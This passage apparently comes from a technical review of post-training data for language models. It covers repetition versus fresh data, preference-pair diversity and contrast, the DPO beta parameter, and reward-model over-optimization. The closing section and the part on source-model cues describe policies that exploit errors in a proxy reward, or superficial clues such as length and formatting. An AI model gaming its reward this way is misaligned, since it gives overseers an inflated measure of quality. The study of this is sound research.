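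A higher score after fine-tuning did not always lead to a higher score after reinforcement learning. Training on the same examples for up to eight epochs gave a higher score after fine-tuning than training for two, but a visibly worse one after reinforcement learning. The 12-billion-parameter Mistral-NeMo kept improving during fine-tuning for up to four epochs, but its final score levelled off after two. For Qwen3-4B, fine-tuning substantially raised the immediate score but lowered the final one.

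In one comparison with Llama3-8B, the model fine-tuned on more varied, unrepeated data was 5% behind after fine-tuning and about 6% ahead after reinforcement learning. Some runs in that set also differed in learning rate, so repetition may not account for the whole difference. Across the Llama runs that varied the number of examples and epochs, the fine-tuning score explained only 43% of the variation in the final score.

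A likely reason is that reinforcement learning depends on the model trying different approaches. It can only reward a correct solution if the model sometimes produces one, and a model that has memorised a small set of solutions may have stopped exploring. Kang and colleagues found that the loss on held-out examples and how often at least one of 64 attempts at a problem succeeded both predicted the final result better than the fine-tuning score did. For the Llama models, the rank correlation with the final result was 0.75 for the fine-tuning score, 0.94 for the held-out loss and 0.95 for the 64-attempt measure.

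The held-out loss also rose in the experiments of Kopiczko and colleagues, who had reason to ignore it because their benchmark scores were improving. They did not go on to reinforcement learning, and their best models had almost perfect recall of the training set and a high held-out loss. Kang and colleagues would expect such models to gain little from reinforcement learning. So a small repeated dataset might look sufficient only because the researcher measured too early. The same could happen with DPO, which developers often place between supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, but Kang and colleagues left DPO to future work.

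### Fresh examples, loss and instruction-following

*Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge, 2026) seems at first to contradict the advantage of repetition. In its experiments, models were fine-tuned on four commercial tasks, with 5,000 examples per task and separate runs of one, two, four and eight epochs. Held-out loss was lowest by about two epochs on every task, and on the harder tasks it was 40% to 120% higher by eight.

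Repeated and fresh examples were also compared with the number of presentations reportedly held equal. Replacing repeated passes over 5,000 examples with fewer passes over 10,000 lowered the held-out loss in all 12 comparisons, by 16% on average. Going from 10,000 to 15,000 lowered it in all 18 comparisons, by 5.9%. But the presentations can't have been equal in those 18 comparisons, because with one, two or four epochs at each size, no run on 10,000 examples has the same number of presentations as a run on 15,000. The 5.9% therefore probably includes the effect of extra updates.

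The conflict with the reasoning experiments is smaller than it looks, because the two papers use different measures of success. In both, more epochs worsened held-out loss but not the task score. When O'Neill and colleagues had a judge model score the answers, the eight-epoch models trained on 5,000 examples did as well as the two-epoch models or better. Fresh examples clearly helped when measured by loss, but the judged scores are inconclusive because the follow-up with larger datasets scored only 50 task examples per model, too few to detect a modest difference.

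Longer training sometimes weakened instruction-following. Scores on IFEval, which tests whether a model obeys explicit instructions such as a length limit, fell with more epochs in about half of the cases. On the worst-affected task, a fully fine-tuned Qwen3-8B fell from 0.73 after two epochs to 0.34 after eight. Evaluating only the trained task would not have revealed these declines.

An eight-epoch run has four times as many updates as a two-epoch run, so the decline may not be due to repetition alone. One further run suggests that optimization is part of the cause. O'Neill and colleagues trained a model for eight epochs at a constant learning rate and compared it with an eight-epoch run whose rate decayed. The held-out losses were nearly equal, at 0.13 and 0.14, but the IFEval score was 0.15 with the constant rate and 0.39 with the decaying rate. Both models had seen the same examples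 equally often, so repetition can't explain the gap. This control helps separate the effects of repetition and optimization, though it is a single run on a single task.

Kopiczko and colleagues held the number of updates equal when they measured forgetting. A model trained repeatedly on 200 examples lost less on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, than a model that saw many examples once. But MMLU doesn't test instruction-following, as IFEval does, and the researchers scored it from the probabilities the model assigned to each option, not from written answers. So repetition could still damage instruction-following while preserving knowledge.

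### LIMA's thousand examples

*LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) is the best-known evidence that alignment needs little data, but it repeated that data many times. It fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model on 1,000 carefully chosen prompts and responses, with no preference tuning. People judged the model's answers equal to or better than GPT-4's in 43% of comparisons. They also tended to prefer it to a model of the same size trained on 52,000 examples, but those examples came from a different source, so quantity wasn't the only difference.

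LIMA's training run lasted 15 epochs with a batch size of 32, which makes about 469 updates, the same number that Mahadik and colleagues used for one epoch of DPO on 60,000 preference pairs. Zhou and colleagues then picked checkpoints by hand from between the fifth and tenth epochs, or roughly 156 to 313 updates. LIMA therefore used very little data but an ordinary amount of training. One pass over its data takes only about 31 updates, so LIMA is not evidence that a model needs only a few dozen updates, or that a checkpoint after the first 1,000 examples of a larger run would be as good.

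LIMA's manual choice of checkpoint also fits the later findings about loss. The model's answers improved during training while its predictions on held-out text got worse, so held-out loss was not a usable guide to when to stop training.

In a separate experiment on quantity, LIMA increased the number of training examples for a seven-billion-parameter model up to sixteenfold and found no improvement in the answers. The hyperparameters stayed the same, which creates the usual problem that more examples presumably meant more updates. If the smallest set had 2,000 examples, 15 epochs at the smaller models' batch size of 64 would again take about 469 updates, and the largest set would take 7,500. The flat curve could mean that neither the extra examples nor the extra updates mattered, or that more examples helped but overtraining cancelled the benefit. A run that repeated the smallest set for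 7,500 updates would have helped to distinguish these explanations.

### Repeated prompts in reinforcement learning

The strongest claim that distinct data hardly matter comes from reinforcement learning. Tan, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, trained models from the Qwen2.5 family on mathematics problems. In one experiment they fixed the product of distinct problems and repetitions:

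$$D_{\text{unique}} \times \tau = D_{\text{total}}$$

where $\tau$ is the number of times each problem appears. The test loss was the share of 500 held-out problems that the model got wrong. It showed no significant increase when each problem appeared up to 25 times. At 100 times there was clear overfitting. The limit lies somewhere between, which leaves a fairly wide range.

The comparison doesn't fully separate the effect of repetition from the effect of problem order. Problems always ran from easy to hard, and each repetition restarted that order. A model that saw every problem once trained on the hard ones only near the end, while a model with 25 repetitions trained on hard problems throughout. A small harm from repetition could therefore have been offset by a small benefit from the repeated ordering. The problems were also all mathematical, and each subset kept the difficulty distribution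 of the full set, so even the smaller sets were fairly representative.

But the main reason not to apply this result to DPO is that repeating a prompt in reinforcement learning doesn't repeat the feedback. The algorithm, GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), has the policy write a group of new responses each time a prompt comes up. It gives each response a reward $r_i$, here one for a correct answer and zero for a wrong one, and then computes

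$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

Training makes responses with a positive $\hat{A}_i$ more likely and those with a negative one less likely.

The same prompt can produce different updates as the policy improves. Suppose the policy writes 16 responses to a problem and gets 4 right. Each correct response has a value of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6, so the update mostly reinforces the rare successes. Several epochs later, the policy gets 15 of 16 right on the same problem. Now each correct response has a value of about 0.3 and the one wrong response about −3.9, so the update mostly discourages the remaining mistake. Once all 16 are right, every value is zero and the prompt affects the policy only through the KL penalty.

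A DPO pair has the same two responses and the same judgement every time it is shown, whereas reinforcement learning generates new responses each time a prompt is repeated. With 16 responses per presentation, 50,000 presentations give the policy 800,000 scored responses, whether 50,000 prompts are shown once or 2,000 are shown 25 times. In DPO, 50,000 pairs shown once contain 50,000 judgements, while 2,000 pairs shown 25 times contain 2,000. Tan and colleagues therefore varied the number of distinct prompts while holding the amount of fresh feedback constant. Their result supports reusing prompts when a cheap, reliable checker can score new responses. It is much weaker evidence about whether a developer could do without most of the human judgements.

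### Would repeated preference pairs work?

No published experiment appears to vary the number of distinct preference pairs while holding the number of updates fixed, for DPO or reward models. The closest is *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, which fixes the number of updates but varies the source of the responses. *Every FLOP Counts* (2025), a report on the Ling models, notes that adding DPO data through repeated prompts did not reliably help and that unique prompts worked better. This finding is more about the variety of prompts than about repeating the same pairs.

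Informal evidence from reward models, which also train on fixed pairs, is conflicting. *Command A* (2025) reports that its reward models memorised the data and that performance collapsed on a second epoch. *A Long Way to Go* (2023) reports no significant fall in accuracy on held-out pairs even after five epochs. According to *RewardBench 2* (2025), one epoch is common practice, but several recent projects got strong results with two or more.

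None of these comparisons holds the number of updates fixed, because a second epoch on the same data doubles it. For Command A, repetition seems more likely than the extra updates to have caused the harm. Its developers trained for one epoch on about 4 million samples, then continued on about 350,000 different, higher-quality ones, and the finished reward model scored 92.7% on the original RewardBench. Extra training on new pairs evidently didn't ruin the model, although this second stage used far fewer samples than a second epoch would have. The differences between the reports could also come from learning rates, dataset sizes or label noise.

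If preference pairs behave like the examples in neighbouring fields, two to four passes over a smaller set should perform nearly as well as one pass over a larger set with the same number of updates. Much of the apparent benefit of more preference data would then come from more updates, which a developer could get without buying more annotations. This is a reasonable first guess for a few epochs, but a much weaker one for ten or more, because the studies disagree about when repetition starts to hurt performance and how to measure the harm.

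Preference pairs may also be worse suited to repetition than reasoning traces. A long reasoning trace has thousands of tokens to learn from, and Olmo3-7B still got about a quarter of them wrong after one epoch. A preference pair has only one judgement, which may be unreliable. When Zhou and colleagues had crowd workers compare chatbot answers, two workers agreed about 82% of the time. A wrong preference label reverses the direction of training for the whole pair, whereas most of a reasoning trace is still useful when its final answer is wrong. Label errors partly average out across fresh pairs, but repeating pairs trains the policy on the same errors every epoch.

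The DPO loss could make this worse, since it gives more weight to pairs that the policy still ranks incorrectly. In the notation used earlier for comparing losses, a pair with $u = -1$ gets about 15 times as much weight in the gradient as a pair with $u = 3$. After several epochs on a small set, a growing share of the gradient may therefore come from pairs that the annotators mislabeled. The updates would not necessarily shrink as the policy learns the other pairs, because AdamW compensates for smaller gradients.

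## Is the gain from more examples or from more varied ones?

Comparing repeated preference pairs with new ones shows whether the new pairs help, but not why. A new pair may bring a new prompt, new responses to an old prompt, a response from a new source model, or a larger difference in quality between the two responses. Any of these might explain why Bernardelle and Demartini's combined dataset improved a model more than twice as much as its largest component did. The distinction matters because their costs differ so much. Another response from an existing model costs almost nothing, while a prompt on a subject new to the dataset may need a specialist to write it and judge the answers.

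### Changing one thing at a time

A researcher can vary each of these while keeping the numbers of pairs and updates constant. Every run below has 64,000 pairs and 500 updates, like the full run in the four-run example.

| What varies | Less of it | More of it |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | 6,400 prompts with ten pairs each | 64,000 prompts with one pair each |
| Responses sampled per prompt | One pair per prompt, picked from 5 responses | One pair per prompt, picked from 50 responses |
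| Source models | All responses from two models | Responses from ten models |
| Contrast | Rejected response slightly worse than the preferred one | Rejected response much worse |

Even these comparisons change more than one thing at a time. With the number of pairs fixed, fewer prompts means more pairs per prompt, so the first row is a trade between prompts and responses. The amount of annotation also changes, since 6,400 prompts with five responses each need judgements on 32,000 responses, while 64,000 prompts with two each need judgements on 128,000. Sampling more responses usually increases contrast too, because the best and worst of 50 are further apart than the best and worst of 5. And a new source model may write better answers.

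### More prompts or more responses to each?

Hou and colleagues tested whether reward models gain more from additional questions or from additional solutions to each question, in an experiment separate from their work on policies. In one series, they used all 11,000 of their mathematics questions and varied the number of solutions to each from 5 to 40. In the other, they kept 40 solutions per question and varied the number of questions, starting with 1,375. The smallest set in each series therefore had 55,000 solutions.

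Hou and colleagues tested each reward model by having GLM4-9B-chat write 4 or 64 answers to each problem in MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, and checking how often the highest-scoring answer was correct. Among training sets of equal size, those with more questions consistently did better than those with more solutions per question, and the advantage was larger with 64 answers to choose from. With 40 solutions per question, performance rose almost linearly with the number of questions, with no sign of saturation at 11,000. The paper doesn't report the number of updates, but if the batch size and number of epochs stayed the same, training sets of equal size also had equal numbers of updates.

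This agrees with what the Ling developers found about unique prompts in DPO. *Tulu 3* (2024), an openly documented recipe for tuning Llama models, also uses a very broad set of prompts, and its preference data starts from 271,000 prompts.

Song, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Data Diversity for Fine-Tuning Language Models in Human Alignment*, reached the opposite conclusion. They started with a public dataset of human preferences about helpfulness and harmlessness, in which each prompt has two responses, and added responses from two other models, Curie and Alpaca. They then divided a fixed number of responses among more or fewer prompts and trained for 4,000 updates in every case. They used two methods. PRO (Preference Ranking Optimization) learns from the whole ranking of responses, while SFT learns only from the top one. These are the average scores that a separate reward model gave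 the trained models, with 48,000 responses in every dataset:

| Model and method | 24,000 prompts, 2 responses each | 16,000 prompts, 3 responses each | 12,000 prompts, 4 responses each |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-1.3B, PRO | 53.8 | 54.7 | 55.3 |
| OPT-1.3B, SFT | 52.6 | 54.2 | 55.1 |
| LLaMA-7B, PRO | 55.2 | 55.9 | 57.5 |
| LLaMA-7B, SFT | 54.6 | 55.5 | 56.1 |

Fewer prompts with more responses scored higher in all four rows, and GPT-4 gave the same ordering when comparing the LLaMA models' answers. The SFT rows are the most informative because SFT never sees the lower-ranked responses, so extra responses can help it only by supplying a better top one. SFT still gained 2.4 points on OPT and 1.5 on LLaMA, about as much as PRO did (1.5 and 2.3). Much of the benefit may therefore have come from better answers to imitate, and little from finer comparisons.

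The two results conflict less than they appear to, because the experiments covered different ranges. Song and colleagues increased the number of responses per prompt from two to four, and Hou and colleagues from five to forty. If the scores of a model's responses are normally distributed, the best of two is on average 0.56 standard deviations above the mean, the best of four 1.03 and the best of five 1.16. The first few extra responses therefore raise the best score much more than later ones do. This also fits Hou and colleagues' policy training, where most of the benefit came from the first four responses per prompt.

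Extra prompts also help less as their number grows. In Song and colleagues' PRO runs on OPT with two responses per prompt, going from 1,500 to 3,000 prompts raised the score by 2.5 points, while going from 12,000 to 24,000 raised it by 1.0. So whether adding prompts or responses helps more probably depends on how many of each the developer already has.

Song and colleagues' design also favoured adding responses in other ways. The added responses came from new source models, so they also made the writing more varied. A reward model ranked all of the responses, so the extra ones required no human judgements. A ranking of four contains six pairwise comparisons, so the dataset with 12,000 prompts held 72,000 comparisons, while the one with 24,000 prompts held only 24,000. The design fixed the number of updates but not the amount of training signal in each. If every batch had the same number of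 prompts, each update in the four-response runs processed twice as many responses.

The models were also trained for different tasks. A reward model has to judge answers to questions it has never seen, and learning from solutions to one geometry problem may not help it much with the next. The policies in Song and colleagues' experiment were trained to be helpful and harmless, which may carry over more easily from one conversation to another.

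### Does the kind of prompt matter?

A dataset can have many prompts that are all similar. Song and colleagues tested the effect of variety at a constant size by adding 6,000 prompts to an existing 6,000, chosen either at random or for sharing little wording with the existing ones. The less repetitive set scored higher in five of six comparisons, but only by about 0.25 points on average across all six. However, overlap in wording is a crude measure of diversity, since two requests for medical advice can share few words and a request for a recipe can share many with a request for a poison.

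Subject matter has much larger effects. In *When Data is the Algorithm*, DPO on a dataset of only programming pairs raised an eight-billion-parameter Llama model's score on HumanEval, a programming test, from 57.9 to 70.7. Its score on the instruction-following test IFEval fell from 72.5 to 69.9, and its average over 14 tests rose only from 50.1 to 50.2. The Tulu 3 preference data, which covers many subjects, raised HumanEval to 67.2 and IFEval to 80.4. The datasets differ in size, so the runs probably also differed in number of updates, but more updates on programming pairs seem unlikely to have improved instruction following.

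### A plateau caused by the way researchers built the pairs

The experiments described so far added extra responses to the training data. *Finding the Sweet Spot* (Xiao, Ye and colleagues, 2025) instead used them as candidates for a single pair per prompt, a design that happens to hold constant almost everything that earlier studies let vary. A policy generated $n$ responses to each UltraFeedback prompt, a reward model scored them, and the researchers kept two. They trained for one epoch at a batch size of 128, so the number of pairs and the number of updates did not depend on $n$.

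The usual rule is to prefer the highest-scoring response and reject the lowest-scoring one. With this rule, Llama-3-8B-Instruct's win rate on AlpacaEval 2, adjusted for the judge's bias toward long answers, rose from 23.8% before training to 31.9% after training on pairs picked from two responses and 45.2% on pairs picked from five. The 13-point gain from two responses to five required no additional pairs or updates. The win rate reached 46.9% with 20 responses, then fell to 43.0% with 60 and 42.0% with 400.

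From this curve alone, one might conclude that about 20 responses per prompt exhaust what a policy can learn from its own samples. Xiao and colleagues showed that the rule for choosing pairs was to blame. With 400 responses per prompt, they tried other choices based on the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of each prompt's scores:

| Preferred response | Rejected response | Adjusted win rate |
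|---|---|---|
| Highest score | Lowest score | 42.0% |
| Highest score | Near $\mu - 2\sigma$ | 49.1% |
| Highest score | Near $\mu - \sigma$ | 48.3% |
| Highest score | Near $\mu$ | 48.2% |
| Highest score | Near $\mu + 2\sigma$ | 28.4% |
| Near $\mu + 2\sigma$ | Near $\mu - 2\sigma$ | 50.7% |

A pair of similar responses teaches the model little, but the pair with the largest score gap is also a poor choice for training. If scores are normally distributed, the lowest of 400 is about three standard deviations below the mean. A response that bad may be broken in some obvious way, so the model can learn to avoid it without learning much about good answers. The training loss fits this explanation, because it was lowest for the extreme pairs even though the resulting model was worse.

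Xiao and colleagues then proposed a simpler rule, in which the preferred response is the highest-scoring of all $n$ and the rejected response is the lowest-scoring of five chosen at random. With this rule, all four models they tested generally improved as $n$ rose from 5 to 200, although one got slightly worse between 100 and 200. They describe the lowest of five as a stand-in for $\mu - 2\sigma$. It is closer to $\mu - \sigma$ for normally distributed scores, but the table suggests that the difference hardly matters.

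The size of the improvement is less certain. Each model kept the same learning rate and $\beta$ for every kind of pair, and pairs with a very large gap might do better with other settings. Xiao and colleagues also cite an earlier result of 48.2% for the same model with the ordinary five-response method, 3 points above their own result. Compared with that figure, 400 responses and a better rule gain only about one point. Even so, a lack of useful data can't explain the decline under the old rule, because the same 400 responses produced a much better model when paired differently.

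### How much contrast is enough?

Contrast can also come from pairing a strong model's responses with a weak model's. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* uses the Tulu 3 prompts and seven Qwen 2.5 models, from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, which make 21 possible pairings. For each pairing, the same eight-billion-parameter model was trained with DPO on a dataset that always prefers the larger model's response. GPT-4o rated a sample of each Qwen model's responses from 1 to 5, which gave the average difference in quality for every pairing.

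Every dataset used the same prompts, yet results improved as the difference between chosen and rejected responses grew to about 0.55 points, then levelled off. A developer whose pairs differ by less than that might gain more from using weaker rejected responses than from adding prompts.

The preferred responses didn't have to be very good. Training on pairs in which the three-billion-parameter Qwen model wrote the preferred response and the 1.5-billion-parameter one wrote the rejected response raised the average score on 11 tests from 57.2 to 63.4. The original Tulu 3 pairs, with responses from much stronger models and judgements from GPT-4o, raised it to 63.0. Once the preferred responses were about as good as what the model being trained could already write, better ones made little difference.

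A toy experiment from the same study shows how a policy can improve beyond its examples. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct normally wrote 5.9 bold section headings per response. DPO on pairs that preferred three headings over two raised this to 81.1, with almost every word becoming its own heading. Reversing the preference lowered the count to 1.1, and pairs with equal numbers of headings left it nearly unchanged at 6.1. SFT on responses with three headings lowered it to 4.4. SFT moves the model towards the example, while DPO moves it in the direction of the difference between the two responses and may move it well past either one.

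Large differences within a pair did not always help. Some small differences did harm, as when pairs that preferred the 72-billion-parameter model's responses to those of the 32- or 14-billion one left the trained model worse than when it started. The researchers suspect that DPO taught it to avoid rejected responses that were much better than its own.

Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, find that the quality of the preferred response matters most, that the rejected response may matter relatively little, and that contrast helps mainly by improving the preferred response. This is hard to reconcile with Xiao and colleagues' result, where changing only the rejected response moved the win rate from 28% to 49%. But most of that range comes from pairs with almost no contrast. Among rejected responses from $\mu - 2\sigma$ to $\mu$, the win rate varied by only one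 point. A plausible compromise is that making the rejected response worse helps until it is clearly worse than the preferred one, after which it helps little and, at the extreme, can hurt performance.

### One pair of source models or many?

Relying on two source models has a drawback that more data can't fix. Suppose the larger model uses bullet points in 80% of its responses and the smaller one in 40%. A policy can then guess which response is preferred by looking for bullet points. *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* gives the accuracy of this kind of guess as

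$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{2}\,\big|p_c - p_r\big|$$

where $p_c$ and $p_r$ are the shares of the preferred and rejected models' responses that have the feature. In this example it is 70%. Doubling the number of pairs from the same two models leaves it at 70%, so the larger dataset repeats the same misleading clue. With a pool of models, the one that likes bullet points is sometimes on the preferred side and sometimes on the rejected side, so the clue becomes less reliable. It doesn't vanish if better models generally use more bullet points.

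The researchers found signs that policies exploit such clues. Policies trained on data from a single pair of models ranked about 27% more of their training pairs correctly than those trained on data from many models, yet they did worse on benchmarks. In most of the single-pair datasets, the preferred response was usually the longer one, as much as 87% of the time. Data from pairs of OLMo 2 models had no such length bias, but formatting helped distinguish preferred responses from rejected ones. On mathematics questions, a simple classifier using only features such as bold text scored a random preferred response above a random rejected one 83% of the time.

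To test whether variety helps by itself, they built a dataset from nine models without a judge. They sorted the models into three tiers by benchmark score and always preferred the response from the higher tier. This dataset gave better results than the average single-pair dataset for three of the four models they trained. Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct's average gain rose from 0.55 to 1.45 points, about a third of the way to the 3.2 points it gained from the original mixture, which used many source models and a judge. Mistral-7B's average gain stayed close to zero. All of these runs had the same number of updates. However, the tiers may have changed the contrast between preferred and rejected responses as well as the variety, and the evaluation included the benchmarks used to sort the models.

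These results conflict with the earlier delta learning study, in which data from a single pair of models worked as well as the Tulu 3 data. That study found another tie on OLMo-2-7B-SFT, at 55.0 against 54.8. In the follow-up, OLMo2-1B-SFT gained 4.8 points from the judged mixture and lost 0.1 points on average from single-pair data. The size of the trained model could explain the difference, and so could the choice of source models, because none of the follow-up's pairs came from the Qwen 2.5 family that had worked best before. Data from a single pair can evidently be enough, but not reliably.

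### Why a wider range of values takes longer to learn

Im and Li (2025), in *Can DPO Learn Diverse Human Values?*, analyse how DPO generalises after a finite number of updates. Their theory explains why one kind of preference data may not substitute for another. In its simplest form, each response is a single token, such as yes or no, and training changes only the model's last layer. Write $u_j$ for the DPO margin on pair $j$, which is positive once the policy favours the preferred response more than the reference model did. Under very small updates, the margin changes at a rate proportional to

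$$\frac{\beta^2}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \sigma(-u_i)\; s_{ij}\; g(x_i)^{\top} g(x_j)$$

where $N$ is the number of pairs, $s_{ij}$ measures whether pairs $i$ and $j$ have the same preferred and rejected tokens, and $g(x)$ is the vector by which the model represents a prompt. A pair helps with another prompt only if the two share response tokens and have similar representations. If the representations are at right angles, their product is zero, and even a million pairs of one kind won't teach the model anything about the other.

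The theorem in an earlier version of the paper, *On the Generalization of Preference Learning with DPO* (2024), assumes that the data covers $K$ values, such as caution about risk. Each has $Q$ prompts that agree with it and $Q$ that oppose it. The prompts for one value form two tight clusters on opposite sides of a shared centre, along a direction at right angles to those of the other values. All prompts in a cluster have the same preferred token and the same rejected token, and different values may share tokens only to a limited extent. If $Q$ is large enough, the policy very probably ranks every training pair correctly by the time

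$$t = \frac{K\,\tau \ln 3}{5\beta^2}$$

where $\tau$ sets the speed of training, and its error rate on new prompts from the same clusters is then at most

$$2KQ^2 e^{-Q^{1/4}/6}$$

The time comes from substituting $N = 2KQ$ into their formula. It doubles when the number of values doubles, but it doesn't depend on the number of prompts per value. With a fixed number of updates, the policy therefore gets less training on each value when the dataset covers more of them. If there are too few updates, variety can look useless or even harmful because the policy has not had time to learn from it. Researchers should compare narrow and varied datasets at more than one number of updates.

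The error bound is much less useful for choosing a dataset size. Even with one value, it falls below 100% only when $Q$ exceeds about 5.6 billion. Im and Li give a tighter version in an appendix, but the simple bound can only indicate the direction of an effect.

They checked the predicted slowdown by fully fine-tuning a LLaMA-2 model on 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 personas, each defined by statements that the model should accept or reject. At the same number of updates, the margins grew more slowly with more personas, on both training and new statements. The experiment didn't fully match the theory, because training changed all the weights and every persona used the same yes-or-no answers. It is encouraging that the trend still appeared, but margins on short statements are a poor test of how a model behaves in conversation.

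### How few prompts can be enough?

Some of the most extreme results on the number of prompts come from on-policy distillation, in which a student model writes responses and a teacher model gives feedback on every token. In *Beyond Prompt Count*, Wang, Lyu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B this way, using a teacher trained on mathematics with reinforcement learning. The student scored 44.7 on competition mathematics when trained on a single prompt and 46.8 when trained on 3,840. Both runs used 3,840 responses in total, so the additional 3,839 prompts added about two points.

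The choice of prompts mattered far more. With a different teacher and 48 prompts, the student scored 42.8 after training on DeepMath, a set of hard problems, and 31.1 after training on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems. GSM8K answers are shorter and so provide less feedback, but a longer GSM8K run with about the same number of tokens still left a gap of 11 points. In programming, the student started at 53.3 and finished between 50.0 and 61.4 after training on a single prompt, so a badly chosen prompt made it worse.

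Mixing prompts can also give a false impression that variety helps. Training on 48 GSM8K prompts gave a mathematics score of 33.9, and replacing four of them with DeepMath prompts raised it to 40.0. But Wang and colleagues got the same score when they trained on those four DeepMath prompts alone for the same 25 updates, so the other 44 prompts had added nothing to the mathematics score. Bernardelle and Demartini's combined dataset would need the same kind of control before anyone could credit its success to variety.

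There was also no simple way to recognise good prompts in advance. Replacing a teacher trained on mathematics with one trained on programming reversed the result, and programming prompts then produced the better mathematics score. In one comparison of eight selection methods, random choice had the best average with both 8 and 48 prompts.

A single prompt still produced thousands of different pieces of feedback, because the student generated new responses throughout training, as in reinforcement learning, and the teacher gave feedback on every token. The results therefore don't show that one preference pair is nearly as good as thousands. They do suggest that prompts may be a smaller bottleneck than feedback, at least for a narrow skill that the teacher already has. For a developer who has to pay for human judgements, a shortage of feedback is more inconvenient than a shortage of prompts.

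## Why might a model stop improving before its preference data run out?

Quality can level off while the remaining preference pairs still contain useful information. The updates may have become too small to change the policy, or the policy may be learning to exploit errors in the reward. The reward model may also be too inaccurate to improve the policy further, or the test may fail to detect a real improvement. None of these is by itself a reason to stop collecting preference data, and an inaccurate reward model is a reason to collect more.

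### When the updates are too small

In terms of a pair's margin, $\Delta = h_\theta(y_w) - h_\theta(y_l)$, the DPO loss is $-\log\sigma(\beta\Delta)$. The derivative of $-\log\sigma(z)$ is $-\sigma(-z)$, and the chain rule brings out a factor of $\beta$:

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial \Delta} = -\beta\,\sigma(-\beta\Delta)$$

So $\beta$ has two effects. Inside the sigmoid, it determines how quickly the gradient fades as the margin grows, which is why a small $\beta$ lets the policy move far from the reference model. In front of the sigmoid, it scales the whole gradient, so a small $\beta$ also slows training down. Working out the size of the gradient for three values shows how the two effects combine:

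| $\beta$ | Gradient at a margin of 0 | Gradient at a margin of 50 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.0007 |
| 0.01 | 0.005 | 0.0038 |
| 0.001 | 0.0005 | 0.0005 |

At a margin of 50, the middle value of $\beta$ gives the largest gradient. With $\beta = 0.1$ the gradient has almost vanished by that margin, and with $\beta = 0.001$ it was tiny from the start.

Kruzhilov turns this into a rough prediction of where training stops. Suppose that updates no longer matter once the gradient falls below some threshold $\tau$, which stands for the noise in the gradients, the decay of the learning rate and the limited length of the run. Setting $\beta\,\sigma(-\beta\Delta) = \tau$ gives the final margin:

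$$\Delta^* = \frac{1}{\beta}\log\left(\frac{\beta}{\tau} - 1\right)$$

The gradient is largest at the start, where it equals $\beta/2$. If $\beta$ is no more than $2\tau$, the gradient is already below the threshold, and the policy should hardly change. Kruzhilov calls this region the dead zone. For larger $\beta$, the final margin rises to a maximum at $\beta \approx 4.6\tau$ and then falls.

To see the effect clearly, Kruzhilov trained Qwen3-4B with plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which simply multiplies the gradient by the learning rate. Every run used the same preference data and the same learning rate. These are some of the results, taken from the epoch in which each run did best on validation pairs:

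| $\beta$ | KL divergence per token | Average margin |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0005 | 0.04 | 16 |
| 0.001 | 0.35 | 28 |
| 0.0025 | 1.00 | 152 |
| 0.01 | 0.54 | 75 |
| 0.04 | 0.13 | 29 |
| 0.3 | 0.01 | 12 |

The KL divergence peaked at an intermediate value of $\beta$, as predicted. The position of the peak implies a threshold of about 0.0006 and a dead zone below about 0.0012. The model can still change within that zone, since the run with $\beta = 0.001$ reached a third of the maximum KL divergence. But with this optimizer and $\beta = 0.0005$, the step size might well prevent extra preference pairs from changing the model much.

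The training loss is a poor guide to whether this is happening. It depends only on the product $\beta\Delta$, so with a small $\beta$ it stays near its starting value of 0.69 even when the policy changes a lot. In one comparison on UltraFeedback, Kruzhilov halved $\beta$ and doubled the learning rate. After the first epoch, the validation losses of the two runs never differed by more than 0.005, yet their KL divergences differed by a factor of about three and their AlpacaEval win rates by about 14 points. Dividing the loss by $\beta$ removes the leading factor of $\beta$ from the gradient without changing which policy minimizes the loss, and makes the loss easier to compare between runs.

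Most developers would never notice the dead zone, because they use AdamW or a similar optimizer, which scales each update by recent gradient sizes. If $m$ is a weight's average gradient and $\sqrt{v}$ its typical recent size, both with the factor of $\beta$ taken out, the update at learning rate $\eta$ is approximately

$$-\eta\,\frac{\beta m}{\beta\sqrt{v} + \epsilon} = -\eta\,\frac{m}{\sqrt{v} + \epsilon/\beta}$$

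where $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant, usually $10^{-8}$, that prevents division by zero. The factor of $\beta$ cancels unless $\beta$ is so small that $\epsilon/\beta$ becomes comparable to $\sqrt{v}$. For Qwen3-4B on UltraFeedback, Kruzhilov estimates that $\beta$ would have to be about 0.00000065 to halve the first updates. The usual default of 0.1 is more than 100,000 times larger.

The dead zone is therefore an unlikely explanation for published DPO plateaus. A decaying learning rate is more likely, since AdamW does not offset it. In either case, the KL divergence should stop growing at about the same time as quality stops improving. If quality rises again when the researcher raises the learning rate and keeps training on the same pairs, the updates were too small.

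### When the policy exploits the reward

Over-optimization is hard to study with human judges, because measuring quality throughout a training run takes a great many judgements. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) replaced the judges with a "gold" reward model of six billion parameters. The researchers used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the higher-scoring response as preferred. They trained smaller "proxy" reward models on 90,000 of these comparisons, then trained a policy to raise a proxy's score. Because the gold model's score defines quality in this experiment, they could measure the policy's true quality at every stage.

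The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell. For reinforcement learning, a simple formula described the gold score well:

$$R(d) = d\,(a - b\log d), \qquad d = \sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{init}})}$$

Here $\pi_{\mathrm{init}}$ is the policy before reinforcement learning, and $d$ measures how far training has moved it. The constant $a$ reflects how useful the proxy is at first, and $b$ reflects how quickly that usefulness declines. The formula doesn't hold very close to $d = 0$, where its slope would be infinite.

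Setting the derivative, $a - b - b\log d$, to zero gives the position and height of the peak:

$$d^* = e^{a/b - 1}, \qquad R(d^*) = b\,d^*$$

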